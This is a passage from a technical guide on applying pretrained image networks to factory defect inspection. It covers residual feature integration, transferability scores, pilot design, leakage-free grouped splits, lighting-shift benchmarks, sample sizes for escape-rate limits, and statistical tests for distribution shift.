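None of these methods helps much if the pretrained features lack what the task needs. For that case, Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025) propose REFINE in *Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*. Each image goes through both the frozen pretrained backbone, which gives features $f_{rep}(x)$, and a small new network, which gives features $h(x)$. A linear head receives the concatenated features. Training changes only the head and the small network, so the small network can learn what the frozen features miss. In one of their setups, the trainable part had 4.88% as many weights as the frozen model.

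Xu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case and up to logarithmic factors, the error of REFINE shrinks at least as fast with more data as that of training from scratch or of a head on frozen features. Their proof is for regression with a smooth target function, and the error above the unavoidable noise is of the order of

$$\rho^{*\,2d/(2\beta+d)}\; n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} + \frac{p}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images, $d$ the number of input values, $\beta$ the smoothness of the target function and $p$ the number of frozen features. $\rho^*$ measures how much of the target function the best head on the frozen features leaves unexplained. The first term is the error from learning the rest from raw images, and it shrinks when good features make $\rho^*$ small. If the features are useless, this term is about as large as the error from training from scratch.

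This guarantee means little for a small set of images. A 52 by 52 wafer map has $d = 2{,}704$. With $\beta = 2.5$, going from 100 maps to 10,000 would reduce the $n$-dependent factor in the first term by less than 1%. Real networks learn from images much faster than that, so the theorem is a reason to try REFINE, but the transfer gain still has to be measured.

In a test using the small photographs of CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues randomly replaced labels in the pretraining data and left the target data clean.

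| Method | 40% of pretraining labels flipped | 80% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 56.05 | 56.57 |
| Head on frozen features | 65.54 | 19.46 |
| LoRA (small trainable additions inside the network) | 65.47 | 22.92 |
| REFINE | 66.23 | 56.58 |

With 80% of the labels flipped, the frozen features were nearly useless, and a head trained on them scored 37 points below training without transfer. REFINE avoided that loss but did no better than training without transfer, which is the best one could expect from features this poor. With 40% flipped, REFINE kept the benefit of transfer and scored slightly higher than the alternatives.

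REFINE doesn't always avoid negative transfer. With a backbone pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it reached 54.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.58% for the network without transfer. The standard deviations were below 0.4 points, so the loss is small but clear. The theorem allows this because it limits how the error shrinks as data grow, so a small loss on a particular dataset is still possible.

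The baselines in these tests were also weak. All the networks scored far below the 94% that Kumar and colleagues cite for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 without pretraining. The main comparisons left out full fine-tuning, which most factories would use, and a strong fine-tuned network might have recovered from the bad labels without a side network.

Another of their experiments is closer to an inspection problem. It used a model pretrained on the gene activity of single cells without their positions in the tissue, which matter for telling tissue regions apart. With 1,000 labelled cells, simple heads on the frozen features had an F1 of 0.24 to 0.29, a network trained from scratch with the positions had 0.47, and REFINE, whose side network also received the positions, had about 0.52. A wafer-map system could similarly feed an enlarged picture to the frozen ImageNet backbone and the original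 grid of chips to a small side network that keeps exact positions. Xu and colleagues' main experiments include no industrial images, so a factory that tries this should also train the side network alone to check whether the ImageNet features help.

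## Choosing a starting network and testing it on unseen lots, tools and products

A factory can download far more pretrained backbones than it can practically fine-tune. Researchers have designed scores that estimate, without fine-tuning, how well each backbone will suit a new dataset. Later tests found these scores unreliable, so an engineer should use them only to shorten the list and then run a pilot on the factory's own images. The pilot needs test images from lots, tools or products that the network never trained on, because a network usually performs better on a random sample of images than it will on the line.

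### Scores that rank backbones without fine-tuning

Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, proposed a score that uses the pretrained network as downloaded, with its old head still attached. LEEP stands for log expected empirical prediction. It takes three steps:

1. Run each labelled inspection image $x_i$ through the network and record $\theta(x_i)_z$, the probability that the network gives to each source class $z$. With ImageNet weights these are classes such as "spider web", which need not make any sense for the image.
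2. For each source class $z$ and inspection class $y$, work out what share of the probability given to $z$ came from images labelled $y$. Call this share $P(y \mid z)$.
3. Use these shares to turn the source probabilities into a probability for each image's true label $y_i$, and average the logarithms over all $n$ images:

$$\text{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{z} P(y_i \mid z)\,\theta(x_i)_z .$$

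As an invented example, take a network with only two source classes, "manhole cover" and "spider web", and four inspection images:

| Image | True label | "Manhole cover" | "Spider web" | Probability of the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | good | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 3 | cracked | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 4 | cracked | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

The probabilities for "manhole cover" add up to 2.0, and the good parts contribute 1.6 of that, so $P(\text{good} \mid \text{manhole cover}) = 0.8$. The same calculation gives $P(\text{good} \mid \text{spider web}) = 0.2$. The probability of the true label for image 1 is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. Averaging the natural logarithms of the last column gives a LEEP of −0.39. A network that gave all four images the same output would score −0.69, and one that separated the two kinds perfectly would score 0.

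The range of LEEP scores depends on the class mix. If 0.6% of the images show defects, a network that gives every image the same output scores about −0.04, very close to the perfect score of 0. An engineer should therefore compute LEEP on a sample with roughly equal classes and compare scores only between networks that processed the same images.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that LEEP can't exceed the average log-likelihood of the best new head on the frozen features, provided that the heads considered include LEEP's own simple predictor. So LEEP is a lower limit on how well a frozen backbone can fit the labelled images. But a good fit to those images doesn't guarantee a good score on new ones, and the proof doesn't cover fine-tuning. LEEP also needs a network with a classification head, which rules out DINOv3 and masked autoencoders. A later variant, NLEEP, avoids this by grouping the features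 into clusters and using the clusters in place of source classes.

LogME needs no source classes either. It passes the inspection images through the backbone and calculates how probable their labels are, given the features, under a linear model. It averages this probability over all plausible sets of weights for the model rather than using only the best set. Features score high if many different sets of weights would explain the labels, and low if only a finely tuned set would. This penalises overfitting, which matters when there are more features than images.

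### How well the scores held up

In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) compared five scores in 715,000 experiments. Each experiment had a set of candidate networks, a target dataset and a measure of how well a score's ranking of the networks matched the results of fine-tuning. The team changed one of these at a time and checked whether the same scores still ranked highest. In the last column below, 1 means that the order of the scores was the same for every target dataset, and 0 means that the orders did not agree at all.

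| Task | LogME best | NLEEP best | LEEP best | Agreement across datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the pretraining data for a network that marks pixels | 56% | 4% | 9% | 0.23 |
| Choosing among 19 designs pretrained on ImageNet | 17% | 73% | 1% | 0.62 |

The best score for one task was close to the worst for the other. The target dataset mattered more than the choice of candidates or measure. This is a problem for a factory, because no published comparison includes its dataset.

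The same study explains some of the early optimism about LEEP. Nguyen and colleagues had tested it on 200 tasks, each made by drawing between 2 and 100 classes from CIFAR-100. Tasks with more classes are harder, and LEEP scores fall as classes are added. When Agostinelli and colleagues built tasks in a similar way, LEEP's rank correlation with the true results averaged 0.88, but ranking the tasks by number of classes alone gave 0.87. With the number of classes held constant, LEEP's correlation fell to 0.42.

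Scores that predict which pretrained network will fine-tune best are even less reliable on small datasets. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) tested seven such scores on eight medical datasets, using ResNet-18 networks pretrained on ImageNet or on other medical images. They drew five samples at each of several sizes, from 5% to 75% of each training set. On 5% of a set of 546 breast ultrasound images, or about 27 images, LogME ranked a network pretrained on blood cells as the best candidate in some samples and the worst in others. Even with all the training images, the scores agreed poorly with the fine-tuning results on every dataset.

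Part of the trouble is that the fine-tuning results the scores have to predict may be too close to rank reliably. On the full ultrasound set, ImageNet weights ranked first of 12 starts by accuracy (0.885) but sixth by AUROC (0.879, against 0.916 for the best). The test set has 156 images, so differences like these may be mostly noise. On the blood cells, all the starts reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, so ranking them means little. The starts did differ clearly on skin images, where ImageNet weights, the obvious choice, had the highest accuracy at 0.874, against 0.809 for the next best start.

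Claßen and colleagues add that none of these scores can warn of negative transfer, because they only rank pretrained networks against each other, on the assumption that using one is better than using none. For three sets of abdominal scans, published ResNet-18s trained only on the target images beat every fine-tuned network in the study, though by tiny margins and with a different training set-up.

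Tests of transferability scores on inspection images are hard to find. *Transferability Metrics for Object Detection* (2023) adapts the scores to networks that draw boxes and cites the scarcity of labels in industry as a motivation, but that is not evidence that the scores work on inspection images. LEEP and LogME are computed from a backbone's frozen features, so the closest industrial evidence comes from comparing frozen with fine-tuned backbones. In single runs by Gharbage and colleagues, fine-tuning reversed the order of the ImageNet and DINOv3 backbones on rubber rings but not on steel strip or X-rays. These results give no reason to expect the scores to work better on inspection images than on medical ones.

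With thirty candidate backbones, it is reasonable to compute LogME on several random samples and drop the backbones that always rank near the bottom, but not to choose among the top three this way.

### Designing the pilot

The direct check is to train the networks and compare them. A pilot that can separate the possible outcomes needs five kinds of training:

| Network | What the comparison tells the engineer |
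|---|---|
| Chosen backbone, fine-tuned | The score of the usual approach |
| Same backbone, frozen | Whether changing the backbone is worth the trouble |
| Same backbone, from scratch | The transfer gain |
| Small network, from scratch | Whether the task needs a large network at all |
| Same backbone after in-domain pretraining | Whether the factory's own unlabelled images are a better source than ImageNet |

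The last row needs an archive of unlabelled images. If the factory has one, it must remove the test images and any others from the same lots before pretraining.

Each network should train on several amounts of labelled data, for example 50, 150, 500 and 1,500 images, with each set containing the smaller ones. Repeating every combination of network and training-set size five times gives 100 runs. The 20 runs with a frozen backbone need very little compute, because the engineer can store the features once and train only the heads. In each repeat, all five networks should get the same training images, so that a lucky sample doesn't favour one of them. The sample has to change between repeats because the ranking can depend on it. When Claßen and colleagues fine-tuned on different samples of the ultrasound images, the network pretrained on blood cells ranked third, sixth or tenth.

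Every network also needs a long training schedule and its own learning rate, chosen on validation images. Claßen and colleagues ran 50 trials of learning rate and weight decay for each pair of source and target. Fewer trials can be enough for a factory, but every network should get the same number, or the pilot will favor the one the engineer tuned most.

Five repeats are enough to detect only fairly large differences. If runs vary as much as in the earlier wafer-map experiments, the 95% interval for the average gain in macro-F1 is about ±0.017 after five repeats. After three it widens to ±0.035, partly because three values give a poor estimate of the spread. A gain of 0.01 would be too small to distinguish from zero in either case. If a gain of that size matters to the factory, it should use its computing time to run more repeats of only two networks.

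### Reading the learning curves

A learning curve plots a network's score against the number of labelled images. The vertical gap between the pretrained and from-scratch curves is the transfer gain at a given number of images, and the horizontal gap is the number of labels that pretraining saves at a given score.

Huang and colleagues measured curves of this kind on electron microscope images from two inspection layers of IBM's wafers. They classified each test image by its nearest labelled neighbours, using features from a frozen DINOv2 network, then repeated the test after fine-tuning the network. The table shows how many labelled images per defect type each method needed to pass 90% accuracy.

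| Inspection layer | Frozen features | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 50 | 5 |
| Layer 2 | 100 | 15 |

Fine-tuning cut the labelling work to between a tenth and a seventh. Adding unlabelled images, with the fine-tuned network's predictions as labels, raised accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points. The team never put images from the same wafer in both the training and test sets, so these results are for new wafers. But there are no curves for ImageNet weights or for a network trained from scratch, so the results don't show how much DINOv2's pretraining helped. Even with 15 labelled images per type and the unlabelled images added, the network mislabelled 16% of the images of one defect type, a weakness that can't be seen in the overall accuracy.

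The slope at the right-hand end matters too, because it shows whether more labels would help. Learning curves often follow

$$e(n) = a + b\,n^{-c},$$

where $e$ is the error with $n$ images and $a$ is a floor that no amount of data removes. Each doubling of $n$ then shrinks the remaining error above the floor by the same factor. Suppose the error is 20% with 250 images, 14% with 500 and 10% with 1,000. The gains are 6 and 4 points, so the next doubling should bring about two thirds of 4, for an error of roughly 7.3%. If the pattern continued for ever, the error would level off at 2%. Extrapolating one doubling ahead is fairly safe, but the estimate of the floor rests on three noisy points and could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

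If a curve has already flattened well short of the target, more images of the same kind won't help much, and the engineer should look at the resolution, the preprocessing or the labels instead. If the frozen backbone's curve is flat while the fine-tuned one's is still rising, the frozen features are the limit, and more labels are worth having only with fine-tuning. If the small network trained from scratch has caught up by the largest training set, the factory may as well use it, since it runs faster and has no ImageNet preprocessing to get wrong.

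### Why random splits flatter a model

All of these curves depend on the test images. The usual method is to set aside a random share of the images, say 20%, for testing. This works if the images are independent, but inspection images come in groups, such as images of wafers from one lot, or ten photographs of one part from the same camera session, with the same lamp, the same dust on the lens and the same scratch. A random split puts some of each group in training and the rest in the test, so a network can score well by recognising the group.

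*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a set of photographs of discarded data-centre hardware, measures leakage between training and test images. It reduces every image to a 64-bit fingerprint and groups images whose fingerprints differ from a central image's by at most 6 bits. The leakage rate is the share of test images with at least one member of their group in the training set. It was 75% under a random split and zero under a split that kept groups whole.

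Few researchers test their networks on unseen objects. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of waste sorting by image. Twenty split the images without grouping them, and nine didn't describe their split. One added a test set from a different day, but none reported keeping all the images of a physical object in either the training set or the test set.

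Leaked images can raise scores a lot. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) started from a clean split of road images and deliberately leaked some in two steps, to 10% and then 20%. F1 and mAP rose by more than 12% at each step. When the split already leaked, leaking more images raised the scores by no more than 5%. The paper uses this difference as a test: if deliberately leaking images hardly changes the score, the split was probably leaking already. The 5% limit comes from one kind of image, so a factory would have to find its own. The score would also hardly change on an easy task where it is already near the maximum.

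Both Jia and colleagues and Vishvajith and colleagues kept each lot of WM-811K wafer maps in a single part of the split. Tolani also merged lots that share an identical map, either directly or through a chain of other lots. This sorted 25,513 defective wafers into 7,952 groups. With so few groups, at least two thirds of the wafers must share a group with another wafer, and a random split would separate many of them.

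### Holding out whole lots, tools and products

The data to hold out for testing depends on what the factory wants to claim. To show that a model works on next month's production of the same part, it is enough to hold out lots, ideally the most recent ones. Showing that it works on a second inspection machine requires test images from a machine that contributed no training images, and showing that it works on new products requires a held-out product. Each test is harder than the one before, and a good score on held-out lots is not evidence that the model will work on another machine.

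A grouped split takes a little more bookkeeping than a random one:

1. Record the lot, part number, product, machine and date of every image.
2. Put images that share a lot or a part into one group, and merge groups that contain near-identical images.
3. Assign whole groups to training, validation and test.
4. Only then rotate, flip or copy images to balance the classes.
5. Calculate the leakage rate, which should be zero.

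*VISION Datasets* (2023), a collection of industrial inspection images, used serial numbers in the file names to keep all images of one unit in the same data split. It also trained a network to measure how similar two defects look, so that near-identical defects would go in the same split. A similarity check like this can still be used when files have lost their serial numbers.

Rare classes limit how many folds a grouped split can have. Tolani compared three and five folds for the wafer maps and chose three, because five would have left too few Near-full maps in the test sets. With only four machines or three products, the simplest approach is to hold out each one in turn, training on the rest and testing on the one held out. The average of three scores is a poor estimate of how the model will do on a fourth product, so the lowest score deserves as much attention as the average.

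A random split is also useful alongside the grouped one, run with the same network and the same amount of training data. The difference between the two scores is roughly how much the network's performance depends on familiar lots or machines. A model that scores 0.95 on the random split and 0.85 on the grouped one needs training images from more lots, and extra images from the old lots will help little.

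### From one glossy part to another

*TransferD2* (Mih, Cao and colleagues, 2023) tested ImageNet-pretrained networks on a product they had not been fine-tuned on. The images come from deflectometry, which finds flaws in shiny surfaces from how they reflect patterns. A screen shows 16 black-and-white patterns, a camera records their reflections in the part, and software combines these into one picture in which scratches and dirt stand out. The team cut 227 pictures of one object into 100 tiles each, giving 1,609 tiles with a defect and 21,091 without. They fine-tuned three networks, then tested them on 100 tiles from one picture of a different object.

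| Network | Accuracy, source object | F1, source object | Accuracy, new object | F1, new object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 95.0% | 0.951 | 91.0% | 0.609 |
| ResNet101V2 | 95.7% | 0.958 | 78.0% | 0.421 |
| InceptionResNetV2 | 95.4% | 0.954 | 87.0% | 0.435 |

Xception's high accuracy on the new object is weak evidence that it transferred well. Its precision and recall imply that only 10 of the 100 tiles were defective, so a model that passed every tile would have been 90% accurate. Xception caught 7 of the defective tiles and rejected 6 good ones.

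Xception's F1 fell from 0.951 to 0.609 for two reasons. First, half of the source tiles were defective, because the team had balanced the classes, but only a tenth of the tiles on the new object were. This change alone would have lowered F1 to about 0.77 if recall and the false reject rate had stayed the same. Second, Xception missed more defects, which accounts for the rest of the fall. Its recall dropped from 96% to 70%, while its false reject rate stayed about the same, going from 5.7% to 6.7%. The new object had only 10 defects, though, so the 95% interval for that recall runs from 35% to 93%, and the ranking of the three networks on the new object could be due to chance.

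The scores on the source object are also too high, because the team split the tiles into training, validation and test sets only after duplicating the defective ones. To balance the classes, they had drawn defective tiles repeatedly, rotating or flipping each copy, until there were 11,350, or about seven for every original. More than 99% of the defective test tiles must therefore have had a copy of the same tile in training. Some of the drop on the new object comes from no longer having these copies in training, and the study can't separate this from the effect of a new shape. It also doesn't include a network trained from scratch, so it doesn't show whether ImageNet weights helped on either object.

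### Benchmarks with changed lighting

Public benchmarks that build a shift into the test set avoid these problems, since every team is tested on the same held-out images. The most useful one for inspection is MVTec AD 2. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* because the best methods on its predecessor differed by less than a point. It has more than 8,000 images in eight scenarios, among them glass vials, cans, rice, fabric and sheet metal. Detectors train only on images of good parts under regular lighting. MVTec, the company behind the benchmark, provides two test sets of the same scenes, one under regular lighting and one under varied lighting. It keeps the labels for both secret, and teams submit their results to a server.

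*From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a public challenge on this dataset. The score is pixel-level F1 in per cent, which, unlike AUROC, requires choosing a threshold for each method. The first four methods listed are challenge entries and the others are established detectors.

| Method | Regular lighting | Varied lighting | Relative drop |
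|---|---|---|---|
| ISVL | 53.8 | 51.4 | 4% |
| RoBiS | 51.0 | 46.5 | 9% |
| SuperAD | 47.8 | 43.2 | 10% |
| Filter-Former | 44.4 | 39.7 | 11% |
| MSFlow | 21.8 | 9.0 | 59% |
| RD++ | 19.2 | 16.7 | 13% |
| SimpleNet | 17.7 | 8.7 | 51% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4 | 8.0 | 48% |
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 | 8% |

Among the established detectors, MSFlow scored best under regular lighting but lost well over half its score when the lighting changed, while RD++ lost little. An engineer who compared them only under regular lighting would have picked the wrong one. PatchCore's score also dropped little, but it was already close to zero under regular lighting. The varied-lighting test set includes some images under regular lighting, so the drops understate the effect of a new lamp.

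The challenge entries did far better on both sets. They used large pretrained backbones, images of at least 448 pixels, and in several cases training images with artificially altered lighting. None included the processing time per image, so it isn't clear whether they are fast enough for a production line.

An average over eight products can hide a complete failure on one. *SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports per-product scores for a method that compares the DINOv2 features of each test image with those of 16 good parts. Under varied lighting, the scores for rice, walnuts, sheet metal and fruit jelly stayed within half a point of their regular values, but fabric fell from 77.4 to 65.3, wall plugs from 13.7 to 6.7, and cans from 17.3 to 1.9. Zhang and colleagues set their thresholds on a public test set that contains labelled defects under every kind of lighting. A factory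 rarely has such images before the lighting changes, so its scores might well drop further.

The kind of change matters as well as its size. *Reproducing INP-Former* split the public test images by lighting condition for two versions of one detector. Overexposure raised the image AUROC of both, by 0.7 and 1.1 points, while underexposure lowered it by 2.6 and 4.0. Under one of the added shifts, the first version lost 5.1 points of AUROC and the second 1.7, but the second's defect localization fell more than twice as much as the first's. Each product has only 15 defective images and 4 to 12 good ones per condition, and these differences come from a single training run.

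Other benchmarks vary more than the light. *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (2023) presents images of aero-engine blades in which the camera angle also changes between training and test. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) lists two more datasets, RAD and RobustAD, with real changes in light, viewpoint or background. It repeats RobustAD's warning that a detector that withstands artificial changes, such as digitally darkened images, may not withstand real ones. Adding the benchmark's artificial test changes to the training images is also a kind of leak. A factory can run a better test by dimming the lamp or moving the camera for an hour and photographing some parts whose condition it already knows.

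### How many defective parts a test needs

Before the model decides which parts to ship, the factory will want a limit on the escape rate. Suppose the true escape rate is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent defective parts. The chance that the model catches all of them is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that escapes are at most 1%, this chance has to be 5% or less when $p = 0.01$:

$$0.99^{\,n} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.07 .$$

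So the model must catch all of 299 defective parts. With 298, a model with a 1% escape rate still has a chance just above 5% of catching them all. If a model catches all $n$ defects, its escape rate is at most about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. For 60 defects the limit is about 5%. With only 10 defects, as on the new deflectometry object, even a perfect result would have allowed an escape rate of 26%.

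Requiring a perfect result is harsh on good models. One with a true escape rate of 0.5%, twice as good as required, would catch all 299 only 22% of the time. Allowing some misses gives it a better chance but needs more parts:

| Misses allowed | Defective parts needed | Chance that a model with 0.5% escapes passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

The engineer has to choose the row before the test. If the model misses one of 299 parts and the engineer then extends the test to 473, the model gets two chances to pass and the confidence is no longer 95%. Adjusting the threshold after a miss and testing again on the same parts also invalidates the 95% figure.

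Finding 299 defective parts on a line with 0.6% defects means checking about 50,000 parts by a method that doesn't depend on the model. Many factories can't check that many and will have to accept a weaker limit, such as 5%, which takes 59 defective parts. Deliberately damaged parts are easier to get, but the result then applies only to that kind of damage. The result from the 299 parts also applies only to their mix of defects. If 280 of them are scratches and 19 are cracks, a model that catches them all could still miss as many as 15% of cracks.

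The calculation also assumes that the parts are independent, and parts from the same lot may not be. If 299 scratches all came from one worn roller, detecting them all is in effect passing a single test. The defects should therefore come from as many lots as possible. The same formula also works for lots. If the model has no escapes in 59 held-out lots, it is likely that at most 5% of lots contain defects it would miss in such a test.

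## Statistical tests for a shift between development images and line images

Held-out lots test a model on past images. Before relying on the model's decisions, the factory can also check whether the images now coming off the line resemble the development images. This check uses a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The check needs no labels, so the factory can start it long before collecting 299 defective parts.

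### A trial run before the decisions count

During the trial, the model processes every part, but the old inspection still decides what ships. The engineer compares a batch of line images with a reference batch from development:

1. Build the reference from development images that the network didn't train on, because networks are usually more confident on their training images.
2. Give the reference the same mix of good and defective parts as the line.
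3. Fix the batch size, the test and the false alarm rate (usually 5%) before the first image arrives.
4. Collect the line batch from several lots.
5. Pass both batches through the same preprocessing and reduce each image to a few numbers.
6. Calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both batches came from the same distribution. A p-value below 0.05 raises an alarm.

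The trial is useless without step 2. If half the development images show defects and only 1% of the line images do, even a perfect classifier gives very different outputs on the two batches, so the alarm goes off on the first day because of a difference in defect rates that was already known.

The usual tests assume independent images, so a batch from a single lot will nearly always differ from a reference drawn from twenty lots, even if nothing is wrong. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, had the same problem with mammograms, which come in sets of four per examination. They sampled and shuffled whole examinations, because treating the images separately would have caused too many false alarms. A factory can do the same with lots. It can also check the test by comparing one group of development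 lots with another, which should raise an alarm about 5% of the time at a 5% significance level. If alarms are much more frequent, ordinary variation between lots is too large for the test as designed.

A test with a true false alarm rate of 5%, run daily, will raise about a dozen false alarms in a year of 250 working days.

The reference set should also stay fixed. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) describes a sudden shift after a process change and a gradual drift, both of which hurt the model's performance, though the production data were not images. A test against the previous day's batch would detect the sudden change but could miss the gradual one, since each day differs little from the one before.

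### Reducing each image to a few numbers

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, far too many to compare directly with a few hundred images.

The simplest reduction measures each image's brightness and sharpness. Brightness is the mean grey level. Sharpness is the variance of the difference between each pixel and the average of its four neighbours, which falls when the image blurs. If either number changes, the engineer can check the lamp or the lens for the cause.

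A test can also compare the features from a backbone, which are 2,048 numbers per image for a ResNet-50. A third option is to compare the inspection model's own outputs, such as nine class probabilities for a wafer map. These require no extra computation because the model already produces them.

An engineer can combine several reductions. In *Trimming the Risk*, Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024) joined a histogram of pixel values to the short code from a variational autoencoder, because the learned code may not capture differences in tone and colour. They used the combination to choose line images for retraining on the model's own labels. On printed popsicle sticks and glass bottles, a filter that applied a confidence check and then this combination kept fewer than 9% of the images the model had mislabelled.

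### Three ways to compare the batches

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one number at a time. Let $F_{dev}(z)$ be the share of development images whose value is at most $z$, and $F_{line}(z)$ the same share on the line. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

$$D = \max_z \left| F_{dev}(z) - F_{line}(z) \right| .$$

If 30% of development images but 45% of line images have a mean grey level of at most 100, $D$ is at least 0.15.

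The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. Nine independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one 37% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests $K$, so the engineer raises an alarm only if at least one p-value is below $0.05/K$.

Separate tests can't register a change that affects only how the numbers vary together. DataEval gives the example of a sensor whose noise used to be independent across channels and becomes correlated. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers jointly. For $m$ development images with features $x_i$ and $n$ line images with features $x'_i$, its squared value is

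$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(x'_i,x'_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x'_j),$$

where $k(a,b) = e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/\sigma}$ is a similarity that equals 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The usual choice for $\sigma$ is the median distance between images. The first two terms are the average similarity within each batch, and the last is twice the average similarity between batches. If images within a batch have an average similarity of 0.6 and images from different batches 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. Without a shift it should be close to zero.

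To find out whether an MMD of 0.2 is large, the engineer pools the two batches, splits the images at random into two new batches and recalculates the MMD, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of these random splits with an MMD at least as large as the original. The amount of computation grows with the square of the batch size.

The remaining method trains a classifier to tell the two batches apart. The classifier learns from half of each batch and then predicts which batch each of the other images came from. If it does no better than chance, there is no sign of a shift. With 500 images in each batch, 500 are left for testing, and the classifier must get about 55% of them right for a significant result at the 5% level. With 50 in each batch, it must get 66% right. The engineer can also look at the images it most confidently assigns to the line to see what has changed.

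### How large a difference raises an alarm

Suppose a wafer-map model has nine outputs and the engineer runs a KS test on each. The threshold per test is 0.05/9 = 0.0056. With $n$ images in each batch, an alarm then requires roughly

$$D > \sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.0056}{2}}\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \approx 1.72\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} .$$

The last column of the table expresses this gap as a shift in the mean of a normally distributed quantity, measured in standard deviations.

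| Images in each batch | Gap needed | Equivalent shift of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 50,000 | 0.011 | 0.03 |

A plain two-sample test detects only drastic changes with 50 images but almost any change with 50,000, so larger batches make it more sensitive without making it more useful. For example, if the test compares mean brightness and the standard deviation is 4 grey levels, 50,000 images would reveal a drop of about a tenth of a grey level from a dimming lamp, which would not affect any inspection model.

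DataEval limits this effect in one of its detectors, which compares the average error of an autoencoder on the two batches. The detector's formula caps the image count at 75, so it raises an alarm only when the average moves by at least about 0.2 standard deviations. An engineer can get a similar result by choosing the smallest change worth acting on and sizing the batch to match.

The gap needed also depends on the size of the reference set. For unequal batches, $\sqrt{2/n}$ becomes $\sqrt{1/m + 1/n}$, so with 500 reference images the gap needed never falls below 0.077, even with a million line images. The number of tests matters much less. With 500 images in each batch, testing 2,048 backbone features instead of nine outputs raises the gap needed only from 0.11 to 0.15.

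The most serious weakness of these tests in a factory is that the model could lose all its recall during a trial run without any two-sample test on the whole batch detecting it. At a defect rate of 1%, a batch of 500 images holds about five defects. If the look of every defect changed so much that the model passed them all, the two curves would move apart by at most 5/500 = 0.01, below the 0.11 needed to raise an alarm. Detecting a gap of 0.01 takes about 59,000 images in each batch, and at that size harmless changes in the good parts also raise alarms.

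Testing the rejected parts separately helps a little. With 1% defects and a recall of 95%, collecting 50 rejected defects requires inspecting about 5,300 parts, and someone has to sort the defects from the false rejects. With only 50 images in each sample, the test can detect only a large change. It also leaves out the defective parts that the model accepted, which matter most.

### The experiments in *Failing Loudly*

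*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the standard comparison of these methods. Its main experiments used small images from MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (photographs, 32 by 32 pixels). Each dataset has ten classes and 10,000 test images.

They changed the test images in several ways and left the reference images alone:

- They added noise at three strengths.
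- They rotated, moved and zoomed the images, again at three strengths. The weakest version used rotations of up to 10 degrees and the strongest up to 90.
- They altered images with tiny changes calculated to fool the classifier.
- They removed some or all images of one class.
- They combined altered images with a changed class mix, in one case keeping only a single class.

For most changes, they altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. They tested batches of 10 to 10,000 images at the 5% significance level and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

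The reductions included the raw pixels, several ways of compressing each image to 32 numbers (among them an untrained autoencoder), and the ten class probabilities from a ResNet-18 trained on the original task. The table shows the share of shifts that some of the combinations detected.

| Reduction and test | 10 images | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, KS tests | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
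| Raw pixels, KS tests | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.61 | – |
| Class probabilities, MMD | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 | – |
| Predicted class only, chi-squared test | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Classifier trained to tell the batches apart | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

KS tests on class probabilities did best overall. Theory predicts that they detect label shift, because a changed class mix has to change the outputs unless the classifier confuses the classes in a way that cancels the change. They also worked for changes in the images themselves, which the theory doesn't cover. This is probably because the ResNet-18 had already learned which patterns matter from tens of thousands of labelled images, while a classifier trained to separate the batches has to learn from half of a small batch. Many of the simulated changes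 also made the images harder to recognise, which directly changes the probabilities. Tests on the predicted class alone did much worse, since confidence can drop from 0.99 to 0.70 without changing the predicted class.

Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that running many separate tests worked about as well as one joint test, despite the Bonferroni correction. This may be because the correction only slightly raises the gap needed for significance, as the thresholds above show.

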